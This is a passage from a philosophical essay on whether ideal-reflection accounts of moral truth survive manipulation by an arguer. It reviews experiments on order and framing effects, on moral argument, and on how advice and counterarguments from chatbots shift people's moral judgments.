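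Some philosophers want to keep "would" even where "might not" seems appropriate. In *‘Might’ Counterfactuals*, Eagle (2007) examines what "might" means, partly in the hope of defusing an argument like Hájek's. If "Tomas might end up a utilitarian" meant only that we can't rule it out, it wouldn't conflict with the claim that he would end up a defender of rights. But the adviser knows that he would become a utilitarian if she started with the lifeboat and a defender of rights if she started with the surgeon.

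Stefánsson (2017) proposes instead that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. A theorist could add that one of these facts concerns Tomas and the surgeon, so that there is a single answer even though the two paths are equally good in every respect that anyone could name. Stefánsson calls such facts unobservable, and develops an account of how we could know them. But ideal-deliberation accounts were attractive partly because they didn't need moral facts that are hard to explain and know. Replacing a basic fact about what the surgeon may do with a basic fact about what Tomas would think does little to avoid that problem.

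### Whether the arguer has to exist

If the theorist counts every possible permitted path, the adviser's paths count even if nobody hires her, and they show that Tomas could reach either view. An arguer who never existed could then leave him with no moral truth about the surgeon, which may seem absurd. But the adviser only reveals a problem in his own attitudes, which support both views well enough that changing the order of topics can change which one he reaches.

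If the theorist counts only the closest worlds, it does matter whether the adviser exists. When we say that a glass would have broken if someone had dropped it, we ignore worlds where bubble wrap suddenly appears around it. We can ignore an imaginary adviser for the same reason, but not one who works down the corridor and talks to Tomas every evening, because the closest worlds where he reflects for a month will probably include her. He would then endorse whatever she wants him to, and that would change if she changed her mind, and perhaps again if she took a job in another city. This seems worse than a gap in the moral facts, since few people will accept that a hospital's staffing can settle whether a surgeon may kill.

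### Influence before reflection and during it

So far the adviser has influenced Tomas by choosing the path during his ideal reflection, but she could also influence him before it starts. Suppose she spends the previous year arranging for him to work with patients who are dying because they can't get a transplant, so that by the time he reflects he is strongly inclined towards the utilitarian principle. He then reflects without her, and every permitted path leads him to the same conclusion, so step 3 is false in his case. On all four readings, the surgeon may kill. The conditions on reflection don't exclude her influence, because she exerted it before the reflection began.

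If an arguer intervenes during reflection, theorists can answer her by giving a better account of which paths of reflection count. But if she intervenes before reflection begins, she changes the account's input. Theorists who object to this have to explain how she differs from parents and schools, who also change that input. This problem is most pressing for Humean constructivists.

Freivogel's simulations give some idea of how the two kinds of influence compare. He gave agents in Beisbart and colleagues' formal model various starting commitments about seven sentences linked by valid arguments. Of the 13,621 starting positions that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) always led to the same one. He also compared pairs of agents who faced the same arguments but started with different commitments. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had a single endpoint, only 648 (27%) shared that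 endpoint. In a further set of simulations that tried every possible starting position, each sentence was accepted from some starts and rejected from others. The endpoints available from a single start included, between them, every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

In this model, then, changing the starting position usually matters more than anything that happens afterwards. But the comparison favours an arguer who works before deliberation starts, because the agent has access to all the arguments throughout and nobody chooses the order in which it considers them. Agents with the same starting position diverge only when the program breaks a tie at random. The starting positions were also random, whereas an arguer could probably change only a few of a real person's commitments, and agents with similar starting positions tended to end up with similar views.

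Accounts like Street's, which don't rely on a process of reflection, avoid the arguer who intervenes during that process, but they have their own version of the gap. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone in a café who judges both that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. According to Street, someone who makes directly conflicting judgments with full awareness hasn't really made either, so neither gives her a reason. It seems to follow that this customer has no reason to order either dish, although both are nutritious and cheap.

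Street can resolve some conflicts by giving priority to the judgment a person holds more deeply. In her example, someone with a nut allergy judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, which turns out to contain nuts. She also judges that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The second judgment takes priority because it is connected to so much else she cares about. But neither judgment about lunch is held more deeply than the other.

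Perhaps the customer's judgment that she ought to eat something gives her a reason to take any sufficient means to that end, including the soup. The paper's reply is that this principle is too permissive, since killing oneself is a sufficient means to stop being hungry. The problem is more serious for Tomas. His concern for numbers and his concern for persons are both deep, so depth may not settle the conflict between them either.

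### Tolerating some indeterminacy

A defender may accept that there are gaps but deny that they matter, since most of our words are vague and we manage. Carlsmith himself notes that there are bald people although nobody can say exactly who qualifies. He adds that partial agreement among endpoints still rules out a great deal. Probably few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so these would be mistakes for him even if his ideal selves disagreed about much else. He might also reasonably defer to any of them over his present self, if each would create a world that he would now consider better than the one he would create without further reflection. Freivogel's results fit this picture. In the simulations that tried every starting position, typically about 870 positions led to an equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different equilibria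 in total.

The comparison with vagueness also suggests how to treat the adviser's influence. Someone shown a series of colour patches that change gradually from red to orange may keep saying "red" well past the middle, and if she starts from the other end she may keep saying "orange" just as long. We say that the middle patch is a borderline case whichever end she started from, and that the order affected her answer but not the colour. A theorist could similarly say that the surgeon case is borderline for Tomas. On that view, the adviser could still change his mind, but she couldn't make either position true.

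I find this the most plausible of the general replies, but how much we give up by accepting it depends on how many moral questions turn out to be borderline. Few people need ideal reflection to know that they shouldn't torture cats. They need it for questions on which they feel pulled both ways, and those are the questions on which an arguer is most likely to be able to lead them to either side. Borderline colours are also easy to live with because little depends on how we classify them, whereas Tomas's committee has to vote. And *Whose expected value?* warns that indeterminacy may spread to our present judgments. If Tomas tries to estimate what his ideal self would think, and his ideal self has no definite view, it is unclear what would make one estimate better than another.

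### Hoping for convergence

The defender may hope instead that reflection converges. Perhaps the order of arguments affects Tomas for a month, but after a thousand years of study he would reach the same view whichever case came first. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but suspects that individual deliberators are fairly sensitive to where they start. Freivogel's 77% does little to support this hope, since he expects that realistic cases, with a hundred or more sentences and no exact measure of how well they fit together, might have many more endpoints. But he also suggests that people who learn that others have reached very different equilibria have a reason to doubt their own and keep reflecting, which the model leaves out. If Tomas could read a transcript of the month in which he heard the other case first, he might revise his view, though it is an open question whether the two versions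 of him would then agree.

Convergence wouldn't rule out control, either. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him as he approaches full information, but is still in some sense wrong. An arguer who met every possible Tomas and persuaded them all of the same thing would also make them all agree, and on the constitutive reading it is hard to say what would be wrong with that agreement.

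Someone with no firm moral views can reasonably bet that reflection will converge. If it does, they gain by following it, and if it doesn't, no endpoint is better than another, so they lose nothing. But if reflection doesn't converge, a woman who is certain that she ought to care for strangers could give up a conviction that matters to her and end up with only the view that her path happened to lead to.

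### Deciding what to value

Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide some of their values for themselves. He adapts a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang between "passive" and "active" ethics. Someone with a passive attitude treats her true values as already fixed by her ideal self and tries to find out what they are, much as a realist tries to find out the moral facts. Someone with an active attitude accepts that she will sometimes have to create a value by choosing it, and that no further standard determines whether she chose correctly.

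He argues that the passive attitude eventually fails on its own terms. Suppose someone believes that whatever she would consider good if she knew everything is good, and she now does know everything. When she asks whether pleasure is good, the answer depends on whether she considers it good. She can settle that only by making up her mind, but according to her theory she should look for the answer elsewhere.

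Carlsmith still wants advice from his ideal selves, but he denies that they have authority over him. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject such a self, even if every process of reflection led to it. He compares the resulting view to existentialism and says he hasn't fully worked it out. He lacks a complete account of how a choice can answer to no standard without being arbitrary, though he is moderately optimistic that there is one.

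This gives Tomas a way to resist the adviser. If what he would endorse after a month with her is only a fact about him, then her ability to change it gives her no power over what is right for him. But this reply gives up step 1 of the argument, since ideal endorsement no longer makes anything true. Tomas would also have to choose which of his possible selves to listen to, and unless he makes that choice alone, the adviser can influence it by the same means, for instance by telling him about the utilitarian self first.

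## Experiments on order and framing in moral judgment

Tomas's adviser could lead him to either view about the surgeon because the example stipulates that Tomas responds to the order of the cases. Researchers have tested whether real people do, typically by showing two groups the same dilemmas in different orders or different words and comparing their answers. The dilemmas are a few lines long, people answer within a minute or two, and nobody argues with them.

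### Wording and order

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another had to die. Half the participants read a version phrased in terms of killing and half read one phrased in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced the answers. Demaree-Cotton (2016) recounts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that, in the trolley case, people agreed more readily with pulling the lever when told it would save the five than when told it would kill the one, though both groups knew that five people would live and one would die.

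In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill varied the order of the cases. One series, which closely resembles the adviser's plan for Tomas, consisted of the trolley, a brain scan that would kill a healthy person and save five others, and a version of the surgeon case. Some participants saw the cases in that order and others in reverse, and everyone rated their agreement with each action from −5 to +5.

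Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that order had no major effect in this series. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the ratings one case at a time and disagreed. Both groups approved of diverting the trolley on average, but people who considered it first gave it 2.9, and people who considered it after the surgeon and the scan gave it 1.5. Ratings of the surgeon hardly changed. The trolley result was statistically significant, but it comes from only about sixty people, and order accounted for 7% of the variation in their ratings.

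Order had a clearer effect when every case in the series was a variant of the trolley problem, and there it accounted for 13% of the variation in ratings of the standard case. In a third series, with five very different dilemmas, order affected one. Petrinovich and O'Neill summarized such effects by saying they "were not always large nor did they always appear".

All these experiments concern the order of whole cases. The order of facts within a single case can matter too, such as whether someone hears about a murderer's childhood before or after the murder. Wiegmann and colleagues cite studies that found such effects in legal decisions and in children's moral reasoning.

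### Which judgments move

Wiegmann and colleagues noticed that people's judgments shifted when they considered an action they normally approve of right after one they condemned. Judgments of actions that people normally condemn stayed about the same, whatever came before. In a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, for example, 94% of participants found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they considered that case first, and 78% did after considering pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The share who accepted pushing him was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. The philosopher Alastair Norcross has seen the same effect in his classes, where far fewer students allow diverting the trolley if he starts with the surgeon case. An experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues largely confirmed the pattern.

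If the pattern holds generally, experiments on order support what happens in only one of the adviser's two months. She could make Tomas uneasy about the trolley by starting with the surgeon, but starting with the lifeboat and the trolley would not make him much more willing to kill for organs. To do that in the example, she also had to argue that his recoil reflects the history of human emotions and not anything about the case. An arguer who could control only the order of cases would therefore find it easier to spread a prohibition than to remove one.

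Several explanations of the asymmetry have been proposed. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, suggest that a first case draws attention to part of its causal story. People then carry their verdict over if they can find a matching part in the second case and would otherwise have judged the two cases very differently. Pushing the man draws attention to the person who dies, and the switch case also has such a person, on the side track. The philosopher Sam Rickless offers a similar account in a comment on a blog post about these experiments. Pulling the switch both kills someone and diverts an existing threat, and which description stands out may depend on what a person has just read.

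People who see the two cases in opposite orders reach different verdicts even after considering both. This makes it harder to call the change of verdict learning rather than bias, even though, on either account, the earlier case draws attention to something that really is present in the later one.

Wiegmann and colleagues also predicted that a judgment would carry over more readily between similar cases. If so, someone who moves from the footbridge to the switch by changing one feature at a time should shift further than someone who moves in one jump. An adviser with a month of evenings would have time to lead someone through these small steps.

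### Whether expertise or reflection protects people

A natural reply from philosophers who rely on judgments about cases is that the participants were amateurs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this reply by giving the same dilemmas to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The cases covered the trolley problem, the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it, and moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills someone is worse than one who hits a tree). The order of the cases affected all three groups' judgments about equally.

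In their second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was the switch case, and the other was either the footbridge case or a version of it in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim in front of the trolley.

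The average rating for the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Ratings for the footbridge and the trapdoor changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2 and from 4.8 to 4.3. The asymmetry appeared again, but in this large sample even the supposedly fixed judgments became slightly more lenient. Order also affected whether people drew a moral distinction between the cases. Among people who saw the switch first, 24% rated it the same as the footbridge, compared with 45% among those who saw the footbridge first.

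The philosophers showed about the same order effect as everyone else, in a study large enough to detect even a small difference. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley literature, claimed expertise on it, or reported that their opinion had been stable before the experiment. Changing the order raised the share who rated the two cases equally from 26% to 56% among professors specialising in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between these groups was not statistically reliable, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons, so it is weak evidence that specialists were more susceptible.

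Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection helps. They asked half the participants for considered answers, told them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, against 49 for the others. They were less likely to treat the two trolley cases as equally bad (39% against 54%), but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection narrowed the gap between the answers given in the two orders.

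The participants thought alone for a minute and a half and learned no new facts, which falls far short of the reflection that Rawls or Brandt had in mind. The result gives no reason to think that order effects would survive months of informed reflection, or that they would disappear. They might fade as a person considered more cases, or become fixed as she tried to make her principles fit together, as happened to Tomas in the small model. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their findings, but they still doubted that a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would change her verdict with the order of the cases.

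The same participants also answered two similar questions, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear accident expected to kill 600. One question described the options by how many people would be saved, and the other by how many would die. In the disease question, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the first question they answered was worded in terms of deaths, and 32% did when it was worded in terms of people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this shift may be rational, since people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts who know the literature should then have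 shown a smaller effect, and they didn't. The two researchers also found that preferences moved closer to an even split when people had just answered the other question in the opposite wording, so hearing both descriptions may help to some extent.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested a wider range of framings in a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They built a moral scenario around each of five known biases. In one, a man on a pier can make a loud noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, which was worded to end with either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. Overall, framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so.

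The results for single scenarios were mixed. Wording like that of the disease question influenced both groups. The shark wording influenced only the laypeople, but the philosophers' advantage there is uncertain because the result would not stay significant after correcting for the number of tests. Neither group was influenced by whether the scenario cast them as the agent or as an observer, a bias that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported in philosophers. So philosophers may have some protection against some framings, but Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell which ones without running the experiment. An arguer who wanted to influence an ethics committee would likewise have to find out by trial which wordings worked on its members.

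### How many judgments a frame changes

Average effects don't show how many people would have given a different verdict under another order or framing, and an account of moral truth needs that number. Demaree-Cotton proposes a simple way to estimate it in her reply to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argued that because framing affects moral intuitions, we can't be justified in relying on them without independent support. She argues that whether we are justified depends on how likely a frame is to determine what someone believes.

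Her main example is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man selling a car lies about a defect. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend. The gap is 22 points, so a randomly chosen person has about a 22% chance of holding a view that the other order would have changed.

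We can apply the same method to the other experiments.

| Judgment | Higher share | Lower share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 94% | 78% | 16 |
| Footbridge and switch are equally bad (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 45% | 24% | 21 |
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger (Haidt and Baron) | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| Trapdoor and switch are equally bad (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 70% | 46% | 24 |
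| The gamble is better, non-philosophers (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 83% | 43% | 40 |
| The gamble is better, philosophers (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 79% | 32% | 47 |

In every row, the evidence is consistent with more than half of the participants giving the same answer either way. These are also among the cases where researchers found an effect, so the gap is probably smaller for moral judgments in general.

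How reassuring this is depends on the account of moral truth. McDonald and colleagues (2021), in a meta-analysis of positive and negative framing, explain that moral intuitionists need the processes behind moral judgments to produce a high proportion of true ones. An intuitionist can therefore accept a modest gap, just as people trust their eyesight despite occasional mistakes. On the constitutive reading, there is no separate truth for a judgment to miss. If a claim is true for a person only when she would endorse it on every path, what matters is whether the car seller is one of the 22% or one of the 78%. The experiment does not threaten the claim for the 78%. For the 22%, if their answers still depended on the order after ideal reflection, there would be no fact about whether lying to the friend is worse.

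A person can sometimes estimate whether her answer depends on the order. Suppose she considered the friend first and judged the two lies equally bad. In that order 34% of people give this answer, compared with 12% in the other order, so about 65% of the people who gave it (22 of every 34) would have answered differently in the other order. If she considered the friend first and still judged that lie worse, her answer probably doesn't depend on the order. Demaree-Cotton makes the general point but sets it aside because people outside a laboratory rarely know what frame they are under, though an arguer who chose the frame would know.

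A gap of 22 points means that at least 22 people in 100 are changeable, and there could be more because some may move in the opposite direction. If 30 people in 100 moved one way and 8 the other, the gap would still be 22. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for this sort of reason that comparing separate groups isn't enough, and they tested four types of framing on the same people. The estimate also leaves out changes in conviction. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if framing rarely changes which intuition a person has, it may change how strong that intuition is. This can matter later, as in the small model, where Tomas's conclusion from the second argument depended on how strongly he already held each principle.

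Moral judgments also change when the framing stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same acts in the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between rounds. Some participants changed their judgments between rounds. According to the researchers' summary, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), answers to these dilemmas, which philosophers designed to be difficult, were no less consistent over time than answers to other moral questionnaires. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people who changed their judgments did not seem to have done so for reasons. Part of the instability may be measurement error, since a person who hesitates between two points on a scale may tick either. But if the instability is genuine, a single answer is weak evidence of what someone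 would endorse, even when nobody has tried to influence it.

Such drift makes framing experiments harder to interpret. If someone sees both versions of a case and changes her answer, the wording may not be the cause, so researchers need to know how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. Drift is also a problem for an arguer, because a verdict she has won may not last.

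Some changes of answer may also reflect a change in the question. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports an experiment in which people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words don't mean the same thing, so someone who gives different answers need not be inconsistent. The results in *Moral preference reversals* are harder to explain away. In six studies with 719 participants in all, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's judgments of which of two actions is morally better can reverse depending on how the researcher asks. If people favor one action under one method of asking and the other under an equivalent method, a theorist who relies on people's considered judgments has to decide which method counts.

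Judgments about what is morally relevant may be steadier than verdicts. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, reports an earlier finding that framing did not affect people's views about whether a feature of a case is morally relevant. Tomas fits this finding, because throughout both months he thinks that numbers matter and that there are things one may not do to a person, and the adviser changes only which of these he puts first.

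### Reasons that come afterwards

When people's verdicts shift with the order of cases, the principles they use to justify them may shift too. In a 2012 blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Eric Schwitzgebel reports that he and Fiery Cushman asked participants in their first study about the doctrine of double effect after showing them all the cases. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why one may pull the switch but not push the man. Of the philosophers who saw the switch first, and so tended to rate the two cases differently, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, pushed in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%.

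Schwitzgebel interprets this as philosophers using their skill mostly to find principles that fit verdicts reached for other reasons. That would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, in which principles are supposed to correct judgments as well as follow them. But the evidence is weaker than it first looked. In the larger 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first and 62% after seeing it second, which is no effect in the expected direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the result may depend on details such as which other cases people see. They did find that philosophers' views on harming someone face to face depended on which case they had read. About 32% of those who had read about the trapdoor thought it morally better to harm someone this way, compared with 22% of those who had read about the footbridge.

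Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied justification more directly in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave people a paper survey of moral opinions, covering general principles and topics in the news, and used a conjuring trick to reverse some of the answers participants had just marked. Some participants then endorsed and argued for the opposite of what they had stated moments before. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness".

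The experiment weakens one way of telling whether a person has reached a conclusion for herself, which is to see whether she can give reasons for it. Participants who defended the reversed answer could give reasons, perhaps good ones, but those reasons can't have led them to mark the survey as they did. So if Tomas can explain fluently why the surgeon may kill, that is not much evidence about how he came to think so. A controlling arguer could not use the experiment's method if the theory bans false information, because the method deceives people about what they said. Someone who defends a position for a minute also may not go on holding it.

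No experiment on order has lasted for years, but philosophers have discussed the trolley problem since 1967, and Michael Otsuka has wondered whether the order in which they met its cases shaped their judgments. Many philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley even onto a side track that loops back to the main one, where it would hit the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Otsuka points out that they first met this case alongside the ordinary switch case. He once taught undergraduates the footbridge case and then a looping variant of his own before they had heard of the switch case, and most who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in both.

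In reply, Schwitzgebel said that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author defends. That check can't settle Otsuka's question, because authors may not present the cases in the order in which they first encountered them. And if nearly all philosophers encountered the cases in the same order, they could have come to agree about the looping case whether or not the order influenced them.

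## Experiments on moral argument and conversation, including with AI systems

The experiments on order and framing leave out argument, the adviser's main tool. Other researchers have tested it by having people read a case for a moral conclusion, or talk with a person or chatbot trying to persuade them of it, and then give their own judgment.

### Reading and discussing arguments

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether people respond to the quality of a moral argument when they have time to think. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, which people usually condemn at once and keep condemning whatever they are told. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is a poor guide to a case where the couple use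 contraception. The weak one was that the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had extra time to reflect. The sample was 142 people from Harvard's study pool, according to Sykora et al. in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*.

The strong argument is the kind that Tomas's adviser used against his recoil from the surgeon. If the result were reliable, a theorist could hope that reflection protects people by making them respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. But *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made any difference. Among 717, the strong argument worked slightly better than the weak one,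 whether or not the students had time to reflect. Two minutes is short, so the replications don't show that longer reflection is useless.

Paxton and his colleagues also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after taking a short test that rewards second thoughts. That result is doubtful too. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 2012 work. In one of them, the reflection test did not make answers more utilitarian. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which thinking about one's reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. So it is unclear whether a few minutes of reflection favours either of the views Tomas might end up with.

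In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Matthew Stanley and his colleagues (2018) had people decide what to do in a dilemma, consider reasons, and decide again. People seldom changed their decisions. But when Stanley et al. (2019) studied judgments of taboo acts, the kind of case Paxton had used, many participants did respond to one reason, the likelihood that the act would cause harm.

The best evidence that moral argument can change what people do comes from Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), who assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.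 In campus food receipts for 495 of the students, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

These students had a text, a teacher and classmates who could disagree, which is closer to the deliberation Rawls had in mind than reading a paragraph alone for two minutes. But the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching changed the students' purchases, and nobody taught a comparable class defending meat-eating. The experiment therefore shows only that teaching can move students in one direction.

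### Advice and counterarguments from chatbots

Chatbots make it easy to argue for opposite conclusions with equal fluency. In an early experiment, Krügel and colleagues (2023) showed people advice from ChatGPT about trolley dilemmas, and their judgments moved towards whatever the advice recommended. The advice was a fixed text, and few people ever face such a dilemma. Landes, Francis and Everett therefore used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026). In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online.

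In their first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six such dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all the advice, which was always selfish for some participants and always altruistic for others. On a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, the two groups' answers differed by about 13 points. It made no detectable difference whether participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable. Participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, against 79 for the altruistic advice. The study had no group without advice, so it can't show how much each kind of advice contributed to the gap.

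In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot questions of their own. Some got useless replies. For example, the chatbot suggested daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three kinds of potted plant to a person who wanted help with lazy teammates. Participants then saw selfish or altruistic advice about the original dilemma, which appeared to come from the chatbot, and answered the dilemma again. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, and the advice influenced those who had seen the useless replies as much as the others.

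The figure of 18.5 points overstates the effect of the advice because it averages the size of the changes regardless of direction. It counts changes by people who moved away from the advice and by people who would have answered slightly differently the second time anyway. Still, participants' answers became more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice.

In the third study, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons given for the recommendations. Good reasons made a recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons, and obviously absurd ones seemed to make it less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people accept each piece of advice if it seems good enough. If so, a theorist of ideal deliberation can discount many of these changes, because accepting a recommendation without weighing any reasons isn't reflection. Tomas's adviser, by contrast, gave him arguments that he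 thought about for a week.

Distrust of AI does not seem to protect people much from being swayed by its moral advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises research with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological, meaning it appealed to moral rules rather than overall results.

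Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person for five in the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against the answer they had just given, read it aloud and judged the dilemma again. After one such argument, 32% reversed their verdict on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma.

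Changing the order in which people see the trolley cases usually shifts their verdicts on the switch case but barely affects their verdicts on the footbridge case. Tamura and colleagues expected footbridge verdicts to be harder to change with arguments too, but they found no significant difference between the two dilemmas. An arguer who wants to weaken a prohibition may therefore do better with arguments than by reordering cases.

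In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, people who had felt less confident were also more likely to do so. This fits the small model of Tomas, in which an argument changed his conclusion only when his two principles started close together. Among the older participants, those who reversed their verdict on the footbridge had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots didn't predict who would reverse.

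The reversal rates probably overstate the effect of the counterarguments. An experimenter sat with each participant, reminded them of their first answer and showed them an argument against it, so some may have changed their answer because they thought the experimenter expected it. Nobody judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, and people sometimes change such judgments for no apparent reason. A person who at first answered "somewhat inappropriate" had to move only one step on the six-point scale to count as reversed.

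### A deontological chatbot and a utilitarian one

The experiment closest to Tomas's two months is in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). People discussed moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots built from GPT-4o, one designed to reason from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones.

They measured the results with process dissociation, a method that separates two reasons why someone might approve of a harmful act. A person who says a surgeon may kill one patient to save five may care a great deal about saving lives, or may just not mind killing very much. The method therefore uses 20 dilemmas of two kinds. In ten, the harmful act would produce the best overall result, so utilitarian and deontological considerations conflict. In the other ten, the harm would achieve too little to be worth it, as when a surgeon kills one patient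 to spare five others a mild illness, so both kinds of consideration count against it.

The method assumes that consequences determine a person's answer with probability *U*. When they don't, the rule against harm determines it with probability *D*, and when neither does, she accepts the harm. She therefore rejects the harm in the second kind of dilemma with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*, and in the first kind with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting one from the other gives *U*, and *D* follows:

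> *U* = (share of harms rejected when the harm isn't worth it) − (share rejected when it is)
>
> *D* = (share rejected when it is worth it) ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten beneficial ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her *D* is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Someone who accepts all twenty harms has a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 0, but would look like a perfect utilitarian if he had answered only the ten dilemmas about beneficial harms. A real perfect utilitarian rejects every pointless harm and accepts every beneficial one. This gives a *U* of 1 and leaves *D* undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to leave out the few participants who answered this way.

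In the first study, people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a chatbot before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 dropped out and two more were excluded, which left 60 who had talked with the deontological chatbot and 64 with the utilitarian one. They had 6,106 exchanges, about two and a half per person on each dilemma. The scores are on a standardised scale where 0 is the average.

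| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles, and neither changed the other score by a statistically significant amount. The utilitarian chatbot, for example, had no detectable effect on people's attachment to the rule against harm.

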